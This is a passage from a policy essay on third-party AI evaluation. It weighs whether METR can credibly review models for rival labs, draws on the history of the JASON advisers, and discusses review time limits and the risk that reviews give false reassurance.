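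What advisers remember is harder to control. The Jasons told the Air Force what they had learned from the Navy, and Branscomb considered this a benefit. METR will work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which are rivals, and its staff could unintentionally carry an idea from one to the other. Separate teams for each company would reduce that risk, but they couldn't make the comparisons between companies that make an experienced outsider valuable.

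Delay is a serious objection if a foreign rival is close behind or if, as in the hypothetical, each week without the model leaves security holes open. Evaluators can save time by starting during training instead of waiting for a finished model. De Mooy also proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer can release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. This limit protects a company waiting on the government, but an agency with its own secret model could stall the reviewers until their time ran out. The review period should therefore start only when the reviewers have access to the model.

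Gyges worries most about false reassurance. He argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check the company, and that presenting METR as a real check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The general worry has some historical support. Officials cited JASON's cautious finding on Brilliant Pebbles as evidence that the weapon had no technical "showstoppers". A company or an agency could use an evaluator's report the same way.

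METR's record so far doesn't look much like that of a captured reviewer. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and in November it disputed whether the company had crossed its own warning threshold. Both times, however, METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low. It may have agreed because the risk was low, but two reviews are too few to tell. The reviews are useful because METR could publish its complaints along with its agreement. In May it posted its original review beside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that people read the original. A cleared panel would need a written guarantee of that right to publish before it began, because the agency would have every reason to quote only the panel's agreement.
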